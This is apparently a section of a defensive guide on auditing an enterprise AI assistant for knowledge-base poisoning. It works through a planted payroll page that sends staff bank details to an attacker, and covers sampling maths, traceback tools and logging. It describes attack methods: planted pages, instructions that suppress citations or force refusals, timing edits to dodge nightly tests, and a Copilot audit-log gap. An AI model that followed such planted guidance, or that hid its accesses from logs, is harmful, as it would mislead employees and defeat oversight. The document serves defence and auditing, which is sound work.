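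Keeping the answers current mostly takes the owners' time. If a set has 60 questions and confirming each answer takes ten minutes a quarter, the total is 40 hours a year, spread over many teams. Payroll should also update its entry in the question set whenever it changes the page, so that the next audit doesn't produce false alarms.

### Different wordings

Staff don't ask questions in the words of a policy, so each test question needs several wordings. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded somewhat less often when they reworded the question, so a test with only one wording could miss a planted page that other employees' questions would retrieve.

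Some versions of a question should be neutral and some leading. "Which address do I send my new account number to?" assumes the false procedure, as an employee might after hearing about it from a colleague. Its wording is also closer to that of the false page, so the search is more likely to retrieve that page. NewsGuard's malign prompts are less useful here because they test whether someone can misuse a chatbot, not what it tells an employee who wants to follow the rules.

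The versions of a question should also range from general to specific. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, an auditor who asked only the three general questions would have found no trace of Pravda. A company whose staff work in several languages needs versions in each language, particularly if it has translated only some of its policies.

### Fresh questions

A question set becomes less informative once the assistant's operators know the questions. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which its AI summaries had failed, those searches no longer produced a summary. Google also said it had updated some of its responses. Both companies may have fixed a wider fault, but repeating the same questions can no longer establish whether they did.

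The same could happen in a company without any dishonesty. If managers judge the assistant's team on 60 known questions, the team will write better pages for those 60, and the answers will improve while the rest of the wiki stays as it was. A dishonest colleague who has seen the list can simply plant her page on a subject it doesn't cover.

It is reasonable to keep about 40 questions fixed, so that results are comparable between audits, and replace the other 20 each time. Someone outside the assistant's team should write the new questions, ideally from those staff have recently asked, and the subject's owner should supply the answers shortly before the audit. If the assistant does much better on the fixed questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the team has probably been preparing for the test.

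Keeping the questions secret makes an audit harder for others to check, which was one of the complaints about NewsGuard. A company can address this by sharing retired questions internally, along with their answers and scores. NewsGuard similarly gives researchers fresh prompts on request.

After the company corrects a page, the auditor should ask the same questions again, because the assistant may not use the correction, particularly if copies of the false page remain elsewhere. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them, and several models gave misinformation both times.

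Even a well-kept set of questions covers only the subjects someone thought to include. A planted page rarely affects answers on subjects other than its own, so an assistant could pass all 60 questions and still give false answers on a subject the set leaves out. To find errors on subjects nobody anticipated, the auditor has to read some of the answers employees received. The more she reads, the rarer the errors she can expect to find.

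## How many answers must be checked: a worked audit of a staff assistant

The number of answers an auditor must read to find a fault grows quickly as the fault gets rarer. In this made-up example, a company's staff ask its assistant 20,000 questions a week. The colleague in the payroll example has planted her false page, and each week all 20 people who ask about changing their bank details get her address, so the page spoils 1 answer in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to any assistant.

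### The detection formula

Suppose the auditor draws answers at random from everything the assistant told staff. Let *p* be the share of answers that the planted page spoils, and *s* the chance that the checker notices a spoiled answer on reading it. Each checked answer then exposes the fault with probability *ps*. If the answers are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail to expose it is (1 − *ps*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one find is

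1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of success, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ps*), which is roughly 3/(*ps*). The table assumes a checker who notices every spoiled answer (*s* = 1) and takes two minutes to read each answer.

| Share of answers spoiled | Bad answers a week | Chance that a sample of 500 finds one | Answers needed for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 99% | 299 | 10 hours |
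| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 39% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 5% | 29,956 | about 1,000 hours |

A sample of 500 answers is plenty to find the most common of these faults but nearly useless for the rarest. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that spoils 1 answer in 10,000, the auditor would have to read everything the assistant wrote for a week and a half.

A clean audit therefore doesn't rule out bad answers. If 0.6% of this assistant's answers were bad, it would give about 120 bad answers a week, yet an auditor who read 500 answers would have a 5% chance of seeing none of them. An audit report should state this limit next to the result.

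The sample also has to cover the whole week. Questions about bank details may cluster just before payday, so 500 answers from one Tuesday could easily include none.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A real checker, whether a person or software, misses some bad answers and wrongly flags some good ones. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the bad answers and flags 1% of the good ones.

A weekly sample of 500 answers then has a 33% chance of finding the false page. On average the company finds it after roughly three weeks, by which time about 60 people have received the bad answer. But there is a 1 in 25 chance that eight audits in a row miss the page, and by then it has misled 160 people.

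Only about 7 flags in 100 are correct. The 500 answers contain on average half a bad answer, which yields 0.4 correct flags, and 499.5 good answers, which yield about five false alarms. A reviewer therefore has to investigate roughly 15 false alarms before finding the first bad answer. If the reviewer grows careless and dismisses half of the correct flags, *s* falls to 40%, the average delay rises to five and a half weeks, and about 110 people get the attacker's address.

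A second formula shows how many people a fault reaches before the audit finds it. Say the auditor reads a share *f* of all answers shortly after the assistant gives them. Each bad answer then has a chance *fs* of exposing the fault, so on average the company finds it after

1 / (*fs*)

bad answers. The rarity of the fault has dropped out. Here *f* is 2.5% and *s* is 80%, which gives 50 people. Weekly audits raise that to about 60 because staff go on getting bad answers while they wait for the next one. A page that spoiled only 1 answer in 10,000 would last about 25 weeks under the same audits but would mislead about 51 people. Rare faults survive much longer, but they don't do much more damage before somebody catches them.

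The auditor can also find the original fault sooner without reading more answers. If she reads 100 every working day instead of 500 on Friday, she finds it after 13 working days on average, when about 52 people have received the bad answer. That is about eight fewer people than with the Friday reading.

The same reasoning applies to finding a fault through complaints. If one recipient in 20 noticed the error and reported it, the first report would come after 20 people on average, well before the audit found the error. However, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records warnings from practitioners that people ignore automated feedback surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. An employee who has emailed her account number to the attacker's address has no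 reason to complain until payday.

### Sampling by topic

Only 400 of the 20,000 questions staff ask each week are about pay, so a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them. All 20 bad answers are among those 400, which means the planted page spoils 5% of pay answers. A perfect checker must therefore check 59 pay answers for a 95% chance of finding the fault, compared with 2,995 answers from the whole collection. The checker who notices 80% of bad answers must check 74 pay answers.

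Sampling by topic also makes each flag more likely to be correct. About four in five flags on pay answers are correct, because the same 1% error rate applies to far fewer good answers for each bad one. Reviewers are more likely to keep investigating flags when most of them turn out to be real problems.

The auditor doesn't know which topic the attacker chose. With a budget of 500 answers and the imperfect checker, she can read 74 answers on each of six topics and 56 from everything else. If the fault lies in one of the six, and each gets about 400 questions a week, she finds it 95% of the time. If it lies elsewhere, she finds it 5% of the time, compared with 33% for a purely random sample. The two methods are equally likely to find the fault when the chance that it lies in one of the six topics is about 31%.

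Most companies could probably beat that. Someone who plants false guidance for money has few subjects to choose from, and pay, supplier invoices and password resets would be likely choices. Wrong answers on those subjects also do the most harm, which favours topic sampling even if the chance is below 31%. Spending the whole budget on the chosen topics would still be a mistake, because only the random part can reveal a fault nobody thought of.

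Software that sorts questions into topics will misfile some of them. If it files a third of the questions about bank details under IT because they mention the HR portal, the chance of finding the fault by checking 74 pay answers falls from 95% to 87%. The company should sort by the question and ignore which document the assistant cited, since an attacker chooses the title and location of her own page.

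Questions about pay also tend to contain personal details. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy, and Rao and colleagues list this as an unresolved problem. Removing names and account numbers before anyone reads the answers would help, but the checker still needs to see any address the assistant gave, because that is what the attacker changed.

A company can use the second formula to set the sample for each topic from the number of people it is willing to see misled. If it wants to catch a false answer about pay after five people on average, and its checker notices 80% of false answers, it has to read a quarter of the pay answers, or 100 a week. Applying the same standard to every topic would mean reading 5,000 answers a week. For questions about the canteen, the company might accept 100 people being misled on average and read 1.25% of the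 answers.

### Weekly audits and tests after a change

A weekly audit looks for bad answers after staff have received them, whereas a test that runs when a document changes can find the false page before anyone asks about it.

After the index takes in new documents, software asks the assistant the same set of questions again and compares the new answers with the old ones. If the answer about bank details has changed and payroll hasn't announced a new procedure, somebody phones payroll. The software only has to detect that two answers describe different procedures, so it doesn't need payroll's rules.

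The test has to run after the index updates. Microsoft says that new documents reach Copilot's index daily, so a test run as soon as the colleague saved her page would query the old index and miss the new page. A test early the next morning could find the page before any employee asked. About 60 people would ask before the random weekly audit found it, and about 21 before a weekly sample of 74 pay answers did.

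Running every question after every change would be wasteful. Suppose the set has 60 questions, each in five wordings, and staff add 40 pages a day. Running the full set after each new page would produce 12,000 answers a day, and a checker that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 120 false alarms. Running it once a night would produce 300 answers and three false alarms.

The company can cut this further by asking only the questions whose retrieved passages now include a new page. A page that never reaches the model can't change its answer, and in the PoisonedRAG experiments planted texts hardly ever reached the model for questions they did not target. If new pages affect a tenth of the wordings on a typical day, the nightly run shrinks to 30 answers, and a false alarm occurs roughly once every three or four nights.

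A stricter version runs the test on a copy of the index and admits new pages to the real one only if the answers on sensitive subjects stay the same. The output audit then becomes an entry check based on a page's effect on the answers, so it can stop a fluent false statement that contains no suspicious wording. But it delays legitimate updates, because a correct new procedure changes the answer just as a false one does, and somebody in payroll has to confirm it.

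Tests after a change miss several things that a sample of real answers can find:

- Subjects outside the question set get no test.
- Emails and files that somebody shared with one person never reach a test account.
- Edits to a page that is already in Copilot's index take effect at once, so a change made after the nightly run has most of a day to mislead people. A colleague who knew the timetable could also restore the correct text before each run, which is a reason to vary the time.
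- A rule may change without anyone editing the page about it.

The vendor may also replace the model while the documents stay the same. A new model may weigh the same passages differently, so the company can rerun the whole set.

Neither method replaces the other. The nightly test covers known subjects quickly and with little work. The weekly sample covers whatever the question set leaves out, but it is slower and takes much more work per fault found.

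### Models as checkers

These samples take a lot of staff time because a person spends two minutes on each answer. A language model could read all 20,000 answers instead. With the same 80% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, it would almost certainly flag the false page in the first week. It would raise about 216 flags in all, but only 16 would be real, and a person would need 36 hours to review them at ten minutes each. Reading more answers raises the chance of finding the false page, but about 93% of flags would still be false alarms.

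Sorting the flags by topic makes most of that work unnecessary. About 20 of the 216 would concern pay, and 16 of those would come from the false page. A reviewer who started with the topic that had unusually many flags for its size would find the fault within minutes.

This calculation assumes that the checker notices 80% of bad answers. Rao and colleagues, who drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, mention models as judges only in an open question about how such a judge should work alongside human reviewers. The experiments from 2026 described earlier give reasons for caution, although none had a model grade a staff assistant's finished answers. The voting models in *TriShieldRAG*, the auditor in Cordon-MAS and the security agents that Park and colleagues tested all judged poorly when the attacker had supplied most of the evidence. The material the checker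 compares the answer with is therefore more important than the choice of model.

A common automatic check tests whether an answer agrees with the passages the assistant retrieved. It catches details the model invented but not poisoned guidance, because an answer that accurately repeats the false payroll page agrees with its source. For such answers *s* is close to zero, so the detection formula gives a chance close to zero even when *n* is large.

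A checker that relies on general knowledge is hardly better, because general knowledge doesn't cover one company's payroll. A useful check compares the assistant's answer with the payroll team's own answer in the question set. The company has no such reference for subjects outside the set. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for deployed systems are often slow to obtain, costly or unavailable.

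False alarms could also be far more common than 1%. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter that looked for contradictions rejected 42% of genuine passages. That filter checked passages rather than answers, and a better checker may raise far fewer false alarms. But even a tenth of that rate would produce 21 false flags in a sample of 500, compared with 0.4 real ones.

The detection formula contains one more hopeful assumption, which is that each bad answer gives the checker a fresh 80% chance. A model that doesn't know the rule about bank details will probably miss all 20 answers in the same way. If 80% really means that the checker notices every error on four subjects in five and none on the fifth, the chance of finding the fault becomes

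0.8 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

The checker would miss one fault in five even if it read every answer, so no sample can raise the detection rate above 80%. Two checkers that work from different evidence, such as a model given payroll's reference answer and a member of the payroll team, are therefore more useful than the same model run twice.

A company can test its own checker at little cost. The owner of each subject writes some believable wrong answers, and the auditor mixes them with real ones in the checker's queue. The wrong answers must never go into the knowledge base, because the assistant could then give them to staff. If the checker catches 40 out of 50, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. The wrong answers should resemble planted guidance, with the right tone and one altered detail, because a checker that catches absurd errors may still miss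 a changed email address. The auditor can also estimate the false alarm rate by running the checker on answers that the owners have already approved.

### What official guidance fixes

None of the official guidance described here sets an audit frequency in days or a sample size for assistants. The report by Rao and colleagues comes closest, but it collects problems and doesn't issue rules. The questions it lists as unsettled include how often to monitor and whether time or events should set the schedule. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked for agreed thresholds for when a drop in performance should trigger a review. The literature search ended in June 2025, so later work may have narrowed some of these gaps.

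A number is most likely to appear in NIST's control overlays, each of which adapts its general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. NIST offers the overlays as an optional starting point. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can fill in those blanks, so one for assistants could in principle set an interval between checks.

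The draft that NIST (2026) circulated in January covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It calls for vulnerability scanning when the organisation deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's own risk assessment. The control does not cover the accuracy of answers, but it supports the idea of testing after a change. A company that applied it to an assistant would have to specify that a new payroll page counts as a significant change, since a reader could easily take the phrase to mean only a new model or new software.

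In the same draft, NIST includes a control on analysing the impact of changes and warns that minor changes to settings can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. It also proposes separate test environments, and a trial copy of the index would be one.

NIST has not yet published its overlay for assistants. It has planned a separate volume on generative AI and expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed assistants among the proposed use cases but offered only one overlay draft, on predictive AI. NIST renamed the page that day, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's work on incidents may lead to further guidance, since MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road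 Map* reports plans to examine how organisations should monitor and log AI systems.

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, addresses poisoning more directly but no more precisely. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends regularly auditing the integrity of the knowledge base, which could mean every night or every year. The advice also concerns the stored documents, whereas an output audit checks the answers.

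On 2 September, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, with rankings that now draw on thousands of real incidents. The ten risks in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* include data and model poisoning, misinformation, and weaknesses in vector search. The list can help a company decide what to look for, but the announcement gives no audit interval. The incident data might eventually show how often planted guidance occurs, which would make it easier to justify spending on audits.

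The numbers are missing for a good reason, as a fixed sample size would suit very few assistants. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on how an organisation uses its system. Checking 500 answers a week would be excessive for a tool that finds canteen menus, yet at a company with 20,000 questions a week, a false payroll page would still mislead 60 people. Guidance could more usefully ask organisations to state how many people they will accept being misled on each subject, and to publish the measured accuracy of their checkers internally.

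Until such guidance exists, a company can fill in NIST's blank itself. For pay, it might require the full question set at launch and after any change of model, a nightly test on the pages that changed, and a check of 20 real pay answers every working day. The daily check would take 40 minutes. If the checker notices 80% of bad answers, a false page that the nightly test missed would affect about seven people before the daily check found it.

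## From a wrong answer back to the document: traceback and logs

Suppose a check of pay answers finds a reply telling an employee to email her new account number to an address payroll has never used. The auditor knows the guidance is bad but not which document caused it, and the assistant will keep giving out the address until the auditor finds that document. If the reply has a citation, that is a good place to start. But planted instructions suppressed citations in the ConfusedPilot tests, and a citation to one false page doesn't show whether other pages make the same claim.

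The payroll team should confirm that the answer is wrong before anyone traces it, because the published traceback methods assume that people report errors honestly. Without that check, somebody could report the correct procedure as a mistake and get payroll's own page removed.

### RAGForensics: search, judge, remove, search again

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which they call the first traceback system for RAG. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the knowledge base, but not to the inner workings of the models, so a company can use it with a vendor's closed model. It works in a loop:

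1. Software runs the question through the assistant's own search and collects the usual number of passages, which was five in the tests.
2. A language model reads each passage separately, alongside the question and the wrong answer. It has to judge whether the passage would lead to that answer, whether or not the answer is true.
3. The software sets aside the passages that would, then searches again without them.
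4. It stops when it has five passages that would not lead to the wrong answer.

Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have planted more pages than the model can read at once. If the colleague saved eight false pages, five of them could fill the five places, and an auditor who deleted only those would find the other three in the next answer.

Zhang and colleagues collected 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on each of three question sets, with five planted texts per question. Two of the attacks were versions of PoisonedRAG, and the third used planted instructions. GPT-4o-mini judged the passages. The ranges in the table cover the three attacks, and the last two columns show what the assistant answered after the software removed the texts it identified as the cause of the wrong answers.

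| Question set | Planted texts missed | Genuine texts wrongly blamed | Attacker's answer after removal | Correct answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0–0.4% | 0.4–1.6% | 0% | 52–56% |
| HotpotQA | 1.2–3.2% | 1.6–2.4% | 6–12% | 40–54% |
| MS MARCO | 0–0.8% | 1.2–2.7% | 0% | 80–84% |

The rates changed little with up to 40 planted texts per question. RAGForensics also missed no more than 4.7% of texts written to mislead the judging model. A more capable judge did not reliably help. With GPT-4o, the share of planted texts missed rose to 7.6% in one test.

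Even a low rate of wrongly blaming genuine passages is too high for automatic deletion, so somebody has to read the blamed passages before removing anything. Each trace examines at least five genuine passages, and at the highest rate in the table, about one trace in eight would blame at least one of them.

Removal nearly always stopped the attacker's answer, but on Natural Questions the assistant then answered only about half the questions correctly (last column), because removing a false page doesn't supply the right answer. The remedy tested was to add a short text containing the right answer, marked with a tag that the model was instructed to trust above other passages. This raised correct answers to between 96% and 100%. The design is risky for a company because anyone who learned the tag could put it on a false page. Having payroll write or restore a clear page is safer, though it may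 not work as well.

Tracing is quick and cheap. A later study by much the same group, described in the next part, reports that RAGForensics takes about as much time and money as the study's own method, at about two seconds and no more than $0.0004 per wrong answer on a machine with eight graphics processors. In the worked audit, the model that checked all 20,000 answers raised about 216 flags a week, and tracing them all would take about seven minutes and cost about nine cents.

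The results could also help a reviewer decide which flags to read first. The false page influenced 20 answers that week, and 16 of them drew flags. A popular genuine page that influenced 1,000 answers would produce about ten false alarms. The counts are similar, but the share of answers flagged is 80% for the false page and 1% for the genuine one, so the reviewer should sort documents by that share. This only works if the company records which passages went into every answer, including answers that drew no flags.

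### When the wrong answer is a refusal

An attacker may want to keep the assistant from answering, as when a planted file marked confidential stopped Copilot from discussing a subject. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, and it missed between 54% and 87% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. After the clean-up, the attacks still worked 55% to 97% of the time across five question sets. The researchers think that instructions in the planted texts misled the judging model.

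RAGOrigin sorts the knowledge base by similarity to the question and gives the passages to the assistant's model in groups of five, rather than asking a model to judge each passage. If the model repeats the wrong answer with the first group but not the second, RAGOrigin stops, with ten passages to examine. If the model repeats it with both, RAGOrigin continues until half of the groups tested don't produce the wrong answer.

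Each passage in this range then gets three scores. One is its similarity to the question. The other two measure how likely the question and the wrong answer are to follow the passage, according to a small language model. The software puts the scores on a common scale, averages them for each passage and splits the passages into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average as responsible for the wrong answer.

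On the five question sets, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine ones, including in the refusal attacks. That makes it the better choice when an assistant unexpectedly declines to answer. But it splits the passages into two clusters and always flags one, even if the model made the mistake by itself. An auditor who uses it should first establish that a document was responsible.

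Both methods begin with a known wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which searches the documents for the attacker's answer without being given that answer beforehand. The paper reports better detection than RAGForensics in less time per question. If these results hold outside the paper's own tests, a company could run such a check before anyone complains.

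### Needle-in-RAG: finding the words inside the document

Deleting a whole document is a poor remedy if the colleague changed one line of a 40-page payroll handbook. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a method that tries to find the responsible words. It hides part of the text that the model read, asks the model the same question again and checks whether the wrong answer has gone.

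The software first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, because this test takes the least computation. If the model still gives that answer, the software hides up to five whole passages, one at a time, to find the most influential. Within that passage it tests up to five sentences, then up to 12 shorter phrases, and keeps halving the most influential phrase to find the shortest piece of text that affects the answer. It can repeat the process for three rounds in case several pieces of text caused the error.

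If hiding a passage changes the answer, that is stronger evidence than a judging model's opinion, because it shows that the answer depended on those words. The test can be less reliable when documents agree. If three false pages give the same address, hiding any one of them may not change the answer.

Cui and Liu tested the method with five attacks and six models on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They scored how closely the text it marked matched the text the attacker had planted, from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing planted words or marking harmless ones. The average score for each attack ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. Up to 13% of the marked text on Natural Questions was harmless, and up to 23% on MS MARCO.

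RAGForensics marks whole passages, so it was bound to score low on a test of individual words, and it scored only 0.03 to 0.14 on Natural Questions. The fairer comparison uses a version that Cui and Liu adapted to pick out a phrase. With four open models, that version scored between 0.36 and 0.72 on Natural Questions, while RAGCharacter scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

The results behind these averages were uneven. With GPT-4o-mini on MS MARCO, the score for one attack was 0.55. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time, so its high scores are based on few wrong answers.

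### Planted text, an old page or the model's own mistake

RAGForensics also tests whether a document caused the wrong answer by removing the passages it flagged and asking the question again. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it. This conclusion can be wrong if the trace missed a planted page, so the auditor should also read the passages retrieved for the repeated answer.

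Needle-in-RAG separates the model's own errors from document-caused errors earlier, by tracing an answer only if it matches something in the passages the model read. On MS MARCO, five of the six models gave answers that matched none of the planted claims in 25% to 48% of cases, and the software does not trace those answers. Cui and Liu's scores measure how precisely the method marks planted words, not how often it correctly attributes an error to the model. A match is also weak evidence that a passage caused the error, since the model can independently make a mistake that also appears in a passage.

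Neither test distinguishes a planted page from one written in good faith that is now out of date. If payroll's old page told staff to email the payroll office, removing it would change the answer just as removing the colleague's page would. RAGForensics would label both as poisoned, because its judging model has instructions to ignore whether the answer is true. This works for fixing the answer, since both pages must be removed or corrected, but a decision about discipline depends on who wrote the page, when, and what the official rule was at the time.

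### Which records make a trace possible

Without records, the auditor has to ask the assistant again and hope to reproduce the wrong answer. The result may differ because the search depends on the employee's permissions and recent files, and the page may have changed. If a colleague restored the correct text after a few days, RAGForensics would have nothing to find.

Needle-in-RAG begins with logging. For each answer, the software records the passages the search returned, the passages the model read, the complete text sent to the model, and where each passage began and ended in that text. These records are enough to repeat one answer exactly, but an organisation also needs details about the documents themselves.

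| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Question, answer and time | To know what the employee read and when |
| Passages returned and passages read by the model, with their ranks | To limit the search to pages that could have caused the answer, and to spot others next in line |
| The text of each passage, or the exact version of its document | To read the page as it was then, even if its author has since changed or deleted it |
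| Author, date and origin of each version | To tell a payroll update from a colleague's edit or an outside email |
| Versions of the model and the index | To repeat the answer under the same conditions |
| Account of the person who asked | To warn that person |

Recording the text takes little storage. If the assistant gives 20,000 answers a week and reads ten passages of about 2 kilobytes for each, that is 400 megabytes a week, or about 21 gigabytes a year. Recording version numbers instead takes even less, but helps only if the document store keeps old versions and ordinary editors can't erase them.

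A trace runs from an answer to the documents behind it. The same records can be searched in the opposite direction, from a false document to every answer that used it. The company needs this reverse search to find the other people who received the address, and an index of documents alone can't provide it.

An organisation can't assume that its AI assistant's audit log is complete. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without logging the access if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft classed the fault as important and fixed it that month. It issued no CVE (a public identifier for tracking vulnerabilities) and did not plan to notify customers, reasoning that they had nothing to install.

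That reasoning covers future answers but not old logs. A company investigating an incident from before the fix might wrongly conclude that Copilot never opened a file. The gap also occurred with answers that had no citation, which are the hardest to trace. Planted instructions that suppressed the citation might also have kept the access out of the log, though that would need testing.

An administrator can check her logs by adapting the invented-fact test for unapproved pages. She asks the assistant about the fact twice, once with a request to leave out the link, and then looks for both accesses in the logs. The test should include a file that reached the assistant by email.

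### Cleaning up

Once the auditor has found the false page, she should copy it, its version history and the relevant logs before anyone changes the page. Deleting the page first may destroy the only evidence of who wrote it. It also warns the attacker, who may have other pages in place.

The next step is to stop the assistant from retrieving the page. If the colleague created it, the company can move it somewhere the assistant doesn't search. If she altered an official page, the owner should restore the last correct version, which keeps the rest of its guidance available. The latest backup may date from after the change, so restoring it without reading it could bring the false text back.

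The index must then be updated to reflect the deletion. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that Copilot went on using a deleted file for a short time, and other products may take longer. The auditor should repeat the original question until the right answer has replaced the false one. In the RAGForensics tests, removal alone often failed to achieve this.

Copies are harder to deal with because colleagues may have saved the assistant's answer in meeting notes, pasted it into a team page or forwarded it by email. A search for the attacker's address will find exact copies but miss pages that describe the false procedure without the address. To find those, the auditor can also run the traceback loop on several versions of the question and read whatever it flags. If the assistant stores memories about its users, those memories may contain the false procedure too.

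The company also has to tell the people who received the bad answer. In the worked audit, the weekly sample found the false page after about 60 people had seen it. With the logs, the company can write to those 60 and ask payroll to check whether any of them has an unexpected change of account. Without logs, it has to warn everybody, and many people will ignore a general notice about a question they don't remember asking. The message should come from payroll and contain the correct procedure. It should also ask whether recipients passed the advice on, since the colleagues they told won't appear in the log.

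Some of those 60 may have received a correct answer despite the false page. The software can separate these from the wrong answers by searching the recorded answers for the address, which is one reason to log answers as well as passages. If the false advice took different forms, a person should read all 60, which would take two hours at two minutes each.

The auditor then adds the question to the question set, if it isn't there already, and lists the false address among the things the answer must not contain. They should also add related questions, such as how to change a home address or next of kin, because the colleague may have done the same with other forms.

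Finally, the company has to find out how the page got in. The author field identifies only an account, and somebody may have stolen its password. Listing everything the account added or changed in recent months would help settle this and may turn up more false pages. If the page came in through a team site with 200 editors, removing one editor's access solves very little.

### What employees give up

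A log that can identify 60 misled employees also records what everyone else asked. People ask a staff assistant about sick leave, debts, pregnancy and how to complain about a manager. If they believe that managers read those questions, they will stop asking them, and a log kept for safety will make the assistant less useful.

An auditor tracing a wrong answer needs the question, the answer and the passages the assistant retrieved, but rarely the name of the person who asked. To warn the people affected, the company needs their names but not everything they asked. It can therefore keep names in a separate file, controlled by another team, and link each name to its log entries with a random number. That team would release names only for answers that used a document its owner has confirmed is false. Separating the names doesn't always hide who asked, because a question about parental leave from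 an office of three people can identify its author.

The log can also undermine confidentiality by keeping text from withdrawn documents. If HR withdraws a salary file that somebody shared by accident, the salaries remain in any log that stores the text of passages. Storing only version numbers avoids the extra copy, but the evidence then disappears if somebody deletes the document and its history. Companies that store the text should restrict the log at least as tightly as the most sensitive document in it, which probably means very few people can open it.

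How long the company needs to keep the names depends on how long a false page is likely to go undetected. With the weekly sample of 500 answers and a checker that notices 80% of bad ones, about a fifth of pages like the colleague's would get through four audits, and fewer than one in a hundred would get through twelve. If the company deleted names after 30 days, it would therefore be unable to reach the earliest victims in about one case in five. Keeping names for 90 days would nearly remove that problem.

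However, 90 days is too short for a page that spoils only 1 answer in 10,000, since more than half of such pages would last longer than that. Keeping everyone's names for a year to cover that case does not seem worthwhile. The company could instead delete the names and questions after 90 days and keep, for a year, a record of which documents went into which answers. It would then know how many people an old false page had reached but not who they were, so it would have to notify all staff.
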